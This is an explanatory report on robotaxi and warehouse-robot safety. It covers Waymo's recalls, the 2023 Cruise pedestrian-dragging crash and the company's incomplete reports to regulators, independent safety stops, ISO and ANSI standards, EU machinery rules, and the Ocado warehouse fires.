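The school districts counted more violations, with 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The totals need not match, because Waymo counted only citations it attributed to this defect, and not every violation leads to a citation. In one Austin case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove past, according to the district's letter in NPR's *Waymo will recall software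 after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district also listed at least five violations that occurred after Waymo had assured it of a software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

NHTSA opened a query into the remedy on 9 November 2026. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said all affected cars had the remedy. Waymo responded that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Federal investigators are also looking at a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

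### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mile-per-hour speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the conditions in which its cars could drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes weather-related controls and map changes meant to keep the cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. Waymo called this an interim measure while it worked on a final one. NHTSA then told the company it still had to describe the recall remedy in an amended report.

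CBS News reported that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits had evidently not kept the fleet out of floods, but they applied only to faster roads, and some of the streets in May may have been slower ones.

### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

The University of York's guidance implies that a car must detect that it is outside its operational design domain before it can reach a safe state in response. A ban on entering closed lanes won't keep a car out of a lane that its software hasn't recognised as closed.

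A company can find the boundary of the domain with the car's own sensors or with outside information such as roadwork schedules, maps and weather reports. In Phoenix, both failed on the same trips. Waymo did not route its cars around the closures, although road crews had planned them and it could in principle have done so, and the cars then failed to recognise the signs on the ramps.

Outside information also has limits. A closure schedule will be wrong if a crew starts early or moves its cones, and it cannot include an unplanned police traffic break. A weather warning covers a whole district, though the danger may be a single dip in a road. Waymo can avoid the district, but then it loses trips that would have been safe.

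In San Antonio, the software detected the water, but the car only slowed and did not reach a safe state. Waymo does not explain why, but stopping at every alarm could block traffic needlessly. Suppose, using invented figures, that one patch of water in 1,000 on fast roads is too deep, and that the software raises an alarm for 99 per cent of deep patches and 2 per cent of shallow ones. It would raise about 21 alarms, 20 of them false, so a car that stopped each time would block fast traffic about 20 times needlessly for each real flood. That is a reason to build a better detector or to slow down early enough to measure the depth, but a poor reason to drive into water that might be too deep.

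The June freeway update has a related weakness. Slowing down in a suspected construction zone helps if the software recognises the zone late, but not if it never does. Remote staff can only help once something has alerted them. A check that does not depend on the car's perception would be less likely to fail when perception does. Waymo could, for example, compare each car's position with a list of planned closures, or bar the whole fleet from a stretch of freeway as soon as one car entered a closed lane there. The second check might have stopped some of the seven entries on 18 May, but the recall report does not give their times or places, so it's unclear whether staff could have acted soon enough.

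School buses are different because they are within the operating domain, and Waymo's software had generally recognised them. The car was required to stay stopped, but the software gave priority to another consideration. This may also have happened in some of the Bay Area incursions, if the software directed the car into a closed lane to avoid another hazard.

Such constraints can't all be absolute, because some traffic rules override others. An officer can wave a car through a red light, for example. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which rule takes priority and when an instruction expires. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind the second November recall, which happened at an intersection on 8 May. An officer directing traffic signalled the Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved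 off although the instruction still applied. It collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

### What would show that a fix works

The easiest test of a fix is to replay the recorded incidents in simulation, where the old software should fail and the new software should pass. If the old software passes too, the simulation is missing whatever caused the problem. A fix can pass these replays and still fail at the next closure, so engineers also have to vary the cones, signs, lighting and surrounding traffic.

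They then need results from real roads, counted per closure rather than per mile. By the arithmetic the last section applied to deaths, about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry would give 95 per cent confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. That assumes the closures are independent, but five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. The cars run the same software, so a layout that misleads one will probably mislead the next. Correct passes by a hundred cars at the same set of cones are therefore much weaker evidence than correct passes by one car at a hundred different sets.

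Time without an incident is also weak evidence that an update worked. The known autumn incidents began on 1 October, about three months after the June update had reached the whole fleet. Waymo could easily have taken those months as a sign of success. The cars may have met few closures while freeway service was returning, or a later release or a new kind of closure may have caused the autumn incidents. Outsiders can't tell without a count of the closures the cars handled correctly.

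Waymo's point about citations has the same problem. A car gets a citation only if somebody catches the violation, and most school buses do not run for much of the summer. It would be more useful to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and what share of them the cars waited for properly. The cars record their surroundings, so Waymo should be able to produce these figures.

The freeway tests with specialists at the wheel can supply many of the missing closures at less risk. But they make failures harder to count, because a good specialist will take over before the car crosses the cones, and engineers must then judge whether it would have entered the closure. If they assume too readily that the car would have corrected itself, they will overestimate how well the fix works.

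An update to another part of the software introduced the school bus defect, so Waymo would need to repeat the bus and closure tests on every release, including releases not expected to affect the results.

Little of this evidence is public. In its 17 June recall report to NHTSA, Waymo promised extra operational protocols and software that would keep cars out of construction zones and detect when they were inside one. The amended report of 2 July describes the changes more fully and adds dates, but gives no test results. The DMV has asked for further evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it reconsiders the ban, but its public statement does not specify a standard for passing.

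### How the crash rate stayed low

Waymo responded to the November recalls by repeating that its cars outperform comparable human drivers. The crash record in the last section supports that claim on surface streets, and the violations do not contradict it, because most violations end without a crash. Suppose each of the 25 school bus violations recorded by Austin and Atlanta had a 1 per cent chance of injuring a child. Together they would be expected to add 0.25 injuries to a record that already contains 183 injury crashes. That increase would be too small to detect in the crash rate, but few parents would accept the risk. The freeway incursions could not affect Waymo's comparison, which excludes freeways.

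Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, but 11 entries are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each entry had a one-in-ten chance of a collision, independent of the others, there would be about a 31 per cent chance of seeing none.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. The total matters to road crews because they are exposed to every Waymo that enters their work zone, however many miles the fleet has driven safely elsewhere.

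In the school bus report, Waymo argued that its cars' sensors for detecting pedestrians and avoiding collisions kept working while the cars passed the buses. That lowers the risk, but the law makes drivers wait because a child can step out from in front of the bus, where the bus blocks the view and looking carefully may not be enough.

Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is fair for estimating overall risk, but the two kinds of violation need different remedies. A human driver's mistake affects one car, whereas Waymo's August 2025 release put the same defect into about 3,000. The company could then send all of them a correction in less than two weeks, far faster than police could correct 3,000 human drivers. This is an advantage only if the correction worked, which NHTSA is still trying to establish.

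## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and the manoeuvre that followed

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended the permits that let Cruise, a Waymo rival mostly owned by General Motors (GM), run cars without drivers. Three weeks earlier, one of those cars had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then driven on with her underneath. Cruise's loss was much greater than Waymo's in 2026, when Waymo lost its access to freeways.

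Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise filed both reports with a state regulator after blacking out many of Exponent's technical passages (Cruise, 2024).

### Two impacts in three seconds

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at Market Street. When the light turned green, both crossed the junction. A woman was walking across the road on the far side, against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her. Its driver later fled.

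| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at about 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She came off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car began to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hit her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her | Slowing |
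| +1.78 | It stopped for the first time | 0 |
| +1.83 | It set off again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | It stopped for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Cruise car had correctly identified both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planning software considered only whether either would get in the car's way, not what might follow if they hit each other.

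Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, more than the 2.9 seconds available in total. Software can react faster, and Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact. That gave it about two seconds to respond after the Nissan hit her, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting her.

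### Why the car moved again

After a crash, a Cruise car would either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

The software inferred the point of impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying on the road, mostly hidden from the laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It ordered the car to stop at the edge of the outermost lane, rather than make the emergency stop it would have ordered for a frontal impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop.

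One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time she was under the car. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. This check did not depend on the car's perception. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues that without it the car would have searched for a stopping place for up to 100 feet or a full block.

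Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was therefore a failure of the intended functionality. The software put the woman in the right category but got the location wrong. Whether it recognised her as a person made no difference, because its crash response treated every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian.

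### When a car should move after a crash

A stationary car can cause a second collision or block an ambulance, so there are good reasons to clear the road after a crash. California's rules at the time defined a minimal risk condition as a low-risk state that a vehicle enters when its driving system fails or a human does not take over. Neither had happened here, so the definition gave little guidance on what to do after a crash. It also described only the final state, and the danger on 2 October came from the manoeuvre to reach it.

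Moving with someone under the car and waiting unnecessarily are mistakes with very different consequences. In an invented example, a car that waits in a city lane for a remote worker has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious crash, and moving would seriously injure anyone underneath. The car should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 1,000. It could probably be that confident after scraping another car's mirror, but not after hitting an unidentified object at 18 mph, moments after losing track of a pedestrian. On a dark freeway, waiting might be 50 times as dangerous, which would raise the threshold to one in 20.

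*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. This rule would have worked here despite the error about location, because the software had already put the object in the same category as a pedestrian. Cruise told regulators that a remote worker was connected when the car set off, but that the car made the decision to move by itself. The car's first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, too short for anyone to intervene.

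### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. It said the updated collision software would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise did not say in the recall report which other crashes would now make a car stay in place, or whether it had corrected the map.

Staying still more often has drawbacks. Smart Cities Dive notes that people had complained about stranded Cruise cars almost from the start of the service in 2022, and had said they interfered with emergency vehicles. Unnecessary braking is also a hazard. In a later recall over unexpected braking, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warned that a driver following closely could hit the car from behind.

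Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, but it had driven only a little over five million miles in total. By the formula used earlier for deaths, it would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence to show with 95 per cent confidence that the update had brought the rate below those estimates, so it had to rely on simulation and old driving data.

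### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 am on 3 October, a Cruise manager posted in an internal channel with 77 employees that the car had moved after the impact. He had worked this out from data at the remote assistance centre. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the remote assistance contractors seem to have known of the dragging almost at once, while the crisis team had to discover it for itself. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where the dragging was discussed.

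Senior leaders then decided not to correct Cruise's public statement, which did not mention the dragging. Press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video of the whole crash and answer any questions. Notes from preparation for the NHTSA meeting record that the deputy general counsel considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody from Cruise raised it in the meeting.

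| Authority | On 3 October | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video cut out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| DMV | Most Cruise attendees recall playing the full video, with glitches; the DMV says the footage ended at the first stop | Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Cruise phoned without mentioning the dragging; the two sides dispute whether it offered the video | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |
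| City transport, police and fire officials | They watched the full video without interruption, asked about the second movement, and Cruise confirmed it | – |

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report and sent it for approval to a group that included the deputy general counsel, but nobody added the dragging. In the second report, on 10 October, Cruise said there was nothing new. It disclosed the dragging in the third, on 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account.

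Safety terms also obscured what had happened. The manager who had posted the 3:45 am message recalled telling the DMV that the car went to a "minimal risk condition", and a colleague remembered this too. Cruise's written answer to the CPUC said that the car had tried to reach this condition by pulling out of the lane, but omitted that it had dragged someone while doing so. The phrase described the manoeuvre's purpose, so a reader could easily assume that the manoeuvre had worked.

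Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which is evidence against a plan to hide the dragging. But the investigators also heard second-hand that a Cruise employee had left the DMV meeting saying the company was "kind of lucky they didn't ask". The investigators worked for Cruise and GM, and they did not interview the regulators.

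### The end of Cruise

The DMV attributed the suspension to the car's response to the crash and Cruise's failure to disclose that response. Cruise then paused driverless service everywhere. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle, and the commission later set the penalty at $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 over the incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise agreed with the Justice Department to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, an admission that went further than Quinn Emanuel's finding. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December, citing the cost and growing competition.

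### Why a safety case needs honest reports

On 2 October, another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which braked and stopped within two seconds of hitting her. An account that ended there would support a claim in a safety case that the Cruise car does not make a crash worse, but the car's manoeuvre over the next seven seconds refutes that claim. A reviewer with only the shorter account could check every step of the argument and still miss the problem.

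Incomplete reports also prevent regulators from making informed decisions. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept driving without anyone at the wheel for about three more weeks. The DMV might have decided differently on 3 October if it had understood what the car had done.

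The same problem affects statistics. Cruise described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, counts five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. It does not give dates for all of them, so some may have happened later or with a safety driver on board. Without dates and a consistent definition, outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise's claim was true.

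Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve every crash report together with a regulatory lawyer. That would help with mistakes like the paralegal's, but regulators would still rely on the company to volunteer bad news. Direct access to the recordings would give them some protection. The city officials noticed the second movement as soon as they saw the video play properly, and NHTSA learned of the dragging from its own copy. Cruise's system had the full recording ready by 2:14 am, more than six hours before the first briefing. Legislators can also penalise silence, as Britain did in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information.

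## Warehouse robots and the separate system that stops them

A check on the Cruise car's wheels, separate from the software that had misjudged the crash, made the car stop dragging the pedestrian. Engineers deliberately give warehouse robots an independent check. One set of programs decides where the robot goes, and a separate, simpler system stops it when someone is in the way.

The programs that choose the route are built for throughput. Fleet software on a central server assigns jobs, plans routes and determines which robot goes first at a crossing. Planning software on each robot turns the route into steering and speed commands.

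The safety function that stops the robot has three main parts. A laser scanner near the floor sweeps a beam across the area ahead many times a second and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. A safety controller, a small computer with duplicated circuits that check each other, compares those distances with a protective field, an area that must stay empty while the robot moves. If anything enters the field, the controller cuts the drive power and the brakes come on. Springs often apply the brakes and an electric current holds them open, so a dead battery or a severed wire also stops the robot.

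The planner has no command to cancel this stop. Many robots also have a larger warning field, and the planner slows the robot when something enters it. Slowing early saves time and wear, but the robot would still stop if the planner failed to slow it down.

### What the safety argument can leave out

The safety case for the warehouse robot rests on two claims, that it will detect people and that it will stop in time, and neither depends on the planner. Even if a bug made the planner steer at people, the robot would stop. The company can therefore rewrite its fleet software every week without repeating the braking trials. Waymo has to evaluate each release again, because the software that drives its cars is also what avoids collisions.

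The planner still affects the risk. A route through a busy packing area puts people in front of the robot far more often than a route along an empty wall, and each encounter is another chance for the safety function to fail.

The safety controller also has to be independent of the planner in practice, and two common connections can weaken that independence. The first is speed data. A faster robot needs a longer protective field, so many scanners store several fields and switch between them. If the controller relied on the planner for the robot's speed, a wrong value could cause it to select a field that was too short. The controller therefore needs its own speed sensors on the wheels.

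The other connection is muting, which ISO's truck standard defines as the temporary automatic suspension of a safety function. A robot that drives under a shelf to lift it must get close to the shelf's legs, which would trigger a stop without muting. If the planner could mute the scanner anywhere, the engineer would have to show that it never did so near a person. It is safer to allow muting only when the safety controller itself detects, for example, a marker on the floor beneath the shelf.

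Some hazards remain even if the scanner, controller and brakes all work.

| Hazard | Why stopping is not enough | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out from behind a rack | The person first becomes visible inside the stopping distance | Lower speed at the ends of racks |
| A wide load hits someone | The beam passes below the load | More sensors, or a limit on load size |
| A robot pins someone against a wall | A stopped robot keeps the person trapped | Wider gaps beside the route, and a way to push the robot back |
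| A tall load falls over | A sudden stop can tip it | Lower speed and gentler braking |
| A robot stops in front of a fire exit | Standing still causes the problem | No-stopping areas in the fleet software |

The planner can carry out several of these remedies, but then the safety case has to cover the planner too. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by moving the limit into the safety controller. For instance, the controller could stop any robot that exceeded 0.5 metres per second at the ends of racks. The requirement to keep fire exits clear is harder to move, because it depends on where the whole fleet is. A scanner also can't protect workers from a battery fire or from the strain of keeping pace with the robots.

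Restarting needs the same care as stopping, as the Cruise crash showed. A robot that starts moving again as soon as its scanner's field is clear could run over someone who has fallen between the scanner and the wheels. ISO's standard has a requirement on avoiding automatic restart, which it defines as resuming operation without outside input.

### What ISO 3691-4 requires

The truck standard, ISO 3691-4, covers the truck's brakes, speed control, steering, stability and load handling, as well as the detection of people. Its second edition dates from June 2023, and ISO has since marked it for revision.

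Some of its definitions prevent easy mistakes. A truck's path is the whole area that the truck, its load and any trailers sweep through, so a protective field only as wide as the chassis is too narrow for a robot carrying a wider pallet. The truck's speed is that of the fastest-moving point on the truck or its load. If a robot makes a quarter turn on the spot in one second, a corner of the load one metre from the centre moves at about 1.6 metres per second.

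The standard takes its performance levels from ISO 13849. The levels run from a to e and limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work when needed. Manufacturers normally build person detection to level d, which corresponds to one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours.

Level d is reliable for a single robot, but the risk adds up across a fleet. If 200 robots each run for 5,000 hours a year, for a million hours in total, about one of them would fail dangerously each year at the weaker end of level d. The failure would hurt someone only if a person got in that robot's way before a self-test or an inspection found the fault, which is why safety controllers test themselves often.

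Verification includes tests for detecting people, which use the leg-sized and body-sized cylinders. These trials can show that the field is in the right place and that a low or narrow object does not slip past the beam, but they provide little evidence of reliability. Thirty successful runs would give 95 per cent confidence only that the robot fails in fewer than about one run in ten. The evidence for level d therefore has to come mostly from analysis of the components, the duplicated circuits and the self-tests.

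The standard also sets requirements for the building, in a mandatory annex on preparing the operating zone, the defined area where a truck works. It separately identifies places within that zone where a person could still be exposed to a hazard, such as low clearances and the points where trucks pick up or put down loads. It does not cover the additional hazards of freezers or of zones open to the public, so anyone running robots in a cold store has to assess those hazards separately.

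### How long the protective field has to be

For a robot driving in a straight line, engineers can calculate the length of the protective field, L, as follows:

L = v × t + v² / (2 × b) + m

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the time from detection until the brakes take effect, b is the rate at which the robot slows, and m is a margin for measurement errors. The formula resembles the one for following distance between cars, except that the obstacle is standing still.

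Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to respond and slows at 1.0 m/s². The engineers add a margin of 0.2 metres.

- Before braking, the robot covers 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 metres.
- While braking, it covers 1.5² / (2 × 1.0) = 1.125 metres.
- With the margin, the field must be 0.45 + 1.125 + 0.2 = 1.775 metres long, or about 1.8 metres.

Suppose the robot carries a load that doubles its total mass. If the brakes supply the same force, it slows at only 0.5 m/s², so the braking distance doubles to 2.25 metres and the field must grow to 2.9 metres. If nobody lengthens the field, the robot will still be moving at about 1 metre per second when it reaches a person standing at the edge of the old one. A slippery floor could have the same effect, and stronger brakes would not help because the tyres would slide.

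| Speed (m/s) | Field with braking at 1.0 m/s² | Field with braking at 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 0.6 m |
| 1.0 | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.5 | 1.8 m | 2.9 m |
| 2.0 | 2.8 m | 4.8 m |

The operator can instead keep the 1.8-metre field and slow the robot to about 1.1 metres per second. If each trip involves 60 metres of driving and 20 seconds of loading, the robot makes 60 trips an hour at the original speed and about 48 at the lower one. The operator would need roughly five robots at the lower speed to do the work of four at the original speed.

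Lengthening the field causes no delay on an empty route, but in a busy aisle the robot will stop more often for people standing well clear of it. If each stop adds five seconds, about three extra stops per trip are enough to cancel the benefit of the higher speed.

These figures assume that the person stands still. The formula for fixed machines allows for a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The robot in the first example takes 1.8 seconds to stop, and someone walking straight towards it would cover almost 2.9 metres in that time, so the field would have to be about 4.7 metres long. With a 1.8-metre field, the two would meet while the robot was still moving at about 1.2 metres per second. A 4.7-metre field would trigger constant stops in most aisles, so a site that uses the shorter one relies on people to notice the robot and not walk into it.

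### What the maker, integrator and user each owe

The numbers in the calculation come from different companies. The maker knows how fast the scanner responds. The integrator, which adapts the robots to a particular site, knows how wide the aisles are. The warehouse operator knows whether the floor is wet on a given day. An American standard, R15.08, which the industry group Association for Advancing Automation (A3) developed in three parts, divides the responsibility among them.

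Part 1, from 2020, is for the maker. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the maker must specify the robot's operating environment in writing and design the robot so that its risk there is acceptable. The maker must also give the integrator and user the information they need, which in the example would include the response time and the braking rate at each permitted load. The 2026 edition reaffirms Part 1 without technical changes.

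Part 2, from 2023, is for the integrator. It covers integrating, configuring and customising a robot or fleet for a site, according to Robotics 24/7's *Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Standard Now Available, A3 Announces at Pittsburgh Conference*. The integrator would choose the protective fields, decide where muting is allowed, and check what happens when robots from different makers meet in an aisle.

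Part 3 is for the user. A3 (2026) published it on 23 April 2026 and says it emphasises risk assessment, safe use over the machine's life, and the management of changes to the application and the "current operating environment". That environment may no longer be the one the maker specified. A manager who approves heavier bins or moves a packing table into an aisle changes the conditions the protective field was designed for, perhaps years after the integrator has left. Under Part 3, the user has to notice such changes and reassess the risk.

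International standards tend to leave out requirements for robot users, which is why A3 wrote an American user standard for fixed robots, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. The gap seems at least as important for mobile robots, because their surroundings change more.

ANSI says Part 1 of R15.08 is mainly for structured and semi-structured workplaces where the people who interact with the robots have been trained. Training makes the shorter protective field easier to justify, but it does not protect untrained people such as visitors or temporary workers on their first day.

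### Machine learning inside the safety function

A laser scanner detects that something is there, but it can't tell a person from a cardboard box, and its beam may pass below a worker on a ladder. A camera with a neural network trained to recognise people could do better at both, but it could also make mistakes that are much harder to predict.

Engineers can add such a camera without weakening the existing safety argument, provided it can only slow or stop the robot and never override the scanner. If the camera misses a person, the robot is then no less safe than it was without the camera. But if the safety case relies on the camera to protect the worker on the ladder, the camera becomes a safety function and needs the evidence required of one.

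That evidence would be difficult to get. Suppose a robot meets someone in its path ten times an hour and the camera misses one person in 10,000. It would miss somebody about once every thousand hours, whereas level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. To match that rate, the network could miss at most one person in ten million. By the arithmetic used earlier for deaths and road closures, engineers would need about 30 million independent encounters without a miss to show this with 95 per cent confidence. The comparison is rough because ISO 13849 deals mainly with faults in the control system, not with a working network's failure to recognise people.

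European law will soon treat some of these systems as a special case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It will apply from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by a law firm. (Legislators originally set 14 January and later corrected the date.)

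Under the Regulation, software can be a safety component. Makers can assess the compliance of most machines themselves, but for a few categories they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to carry out assessments. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six of these categories, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

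The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out. The term could mean only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or it could include a network that learned from images in the factory and never changes again, which describes most machine learning in use. Gowling WLG takes the broad view that any machine learning in a safety function needs a notified body. The word "evolving" fits the narrow reading better, but the broad one makes more sense for safety. A network that no longer changes is easier to test because earlier results still apply, but nobody can read and check its rules as they could with a conventional safety controller.

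The EU's AI Act was going to add further duties for these components, on matters such as training data and quality management. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and required the European Commission to write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation.

European trade unions object to the delay. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* presents their view and says the Commission has until August 2028. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show whether the sensors, training data or software was at fault. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that the Machinery Regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full, and that makers can rely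 on AI Act standards in the meantime.

There will be rules in 2027, but there may be no agreed way to test a trained person-detector against them. The 2026 regulation acknowledges delays in preparing the AI Act's standards. Notified bodies may each have to decide what miss rate is acceptable and how many test images are enough, and they may decide differently.

The 2026 regulation also clarifies which AI systems count as safety components under the AI Act. To count, a system must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that serves only to improve performance or automate work does not count, even inside a regulated machine. Engineers divide the safety function from the planner in a similar way. The unions' forklift brake would count, and a route planner usually would not. However, the provider determines the intended purpose, so a company could describe its planner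 as an efficiency tool while relying on it to slow the robot at the ends of racks. Assessors therefore need to read the safety case as well as the product description.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

The design depends on a robot staying where it is when it loses power, but a two-legged robot may fall over. The top of a rigid 1.7-metre pole toppling about its foot would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, several times faster than a wheeled robot drives. A robot with limp joints would crumple rather than fall like a pole, but it could still land on someone beside or behind it, where a forward protective field does not reach.

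The existing standards do not cover this. According to ISO's proposal for a new one, the truck standard excludes robots that actively balance themselves, the industrial robot standards do not cover the risks of moving around, and companies are already using such robots. China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to an official quoted in Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, though many of them will not be used in warehouses.

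The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", including four-legged robots and those that balance on wheels. By June 2026, ISO had sent a draft to the committee for consultation, but the draft still has to go through a wider ISO vote. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in mid-2028. Requirements for integrating these robots into a workplace will come later, in a second part.

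Instead of cutting the power immediately, the robot can make a controlled stop, crouching or sitting down before its motors switch off. But this needs working motors, a charged battery and software that can keep the robot balanced on the way down. The balancing software then becomes part of the safety function, so the safety argument has to cover the robot's most complicated software. A fault in that software could both cause the emergency and prevent the robot from sitting down safely.

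Until engineers can show that such a stop is reliable enough, they can keep people out of the robot's reach. A fenced area could have a gate that stays locked until the robot has sat down and a separate sensor has confirmed it. Engineers could also mount the robot's arms and torso on a heavy wheeled base that stays upright without power. The robot then couldn't climb stairs, but they could still stop it by simply cutting the power.

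## The Ocado warehouse fires and injuries in robotic warehouses

Some warehouses keep people out of the robots' space altogether. Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells its technology to other supermarkets, stores goods in a dense block of stacked bins called a grid. Robots drive across the top and lift out the bins they need. Ocado did not design the grids for people to enter, so a robot has little chance of hitting anyone. But two of these warehouses have caught fire, at Andover in Hampshire in 2019 and at Erith in south-east London in 2021.

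### Andover, 2019

The Andover warehouse had two grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 wide and 6 high. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the first hour of the fire on 5 February, partly from Ocado's security camera footage.

| Time | What happened | Minutes after ignition |
|---|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electric arc started a fire while a robot was charging | 0 |
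| 02:15 | An engineer saw the fire | 34 |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers came on | 45 |
| Shortly afterwards | Staff turned the sprinklers off for five minutes | – |
| About 02:40 | Staff had turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service | About 60 |

Ocado, its insurer FM Global and the fire service traced the fire to an electrical fault in an early model of charging unit, which set a robot's plastic lid on fire, according to Euronews (2019).

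The building had a system that sampled the air for smoke, but it missed the fire. The fire authority does not explain why. Smoke from one burning lid may have been too thin to detect in a building of about 500,000 cubic metres.

FM Global had designed the sprinklers to hold a fire in check until firefighters arrived, so someone had to call them promptly. Engineers instead tried to put the fire out themselves. The fire grew significantly during the five minutes when the water was shut off, and the authority considers the shut-off a significant reason why the sprinklers failed. Staff at Andover could shut off the sprinklers, whereas a warehouse robot's planner cannot cancel a safety stop. Staff need to be able to shut off the water for repairs or after a false alarm, but the warehouse could require the fire service's agreement before they do so during a suspected fire.

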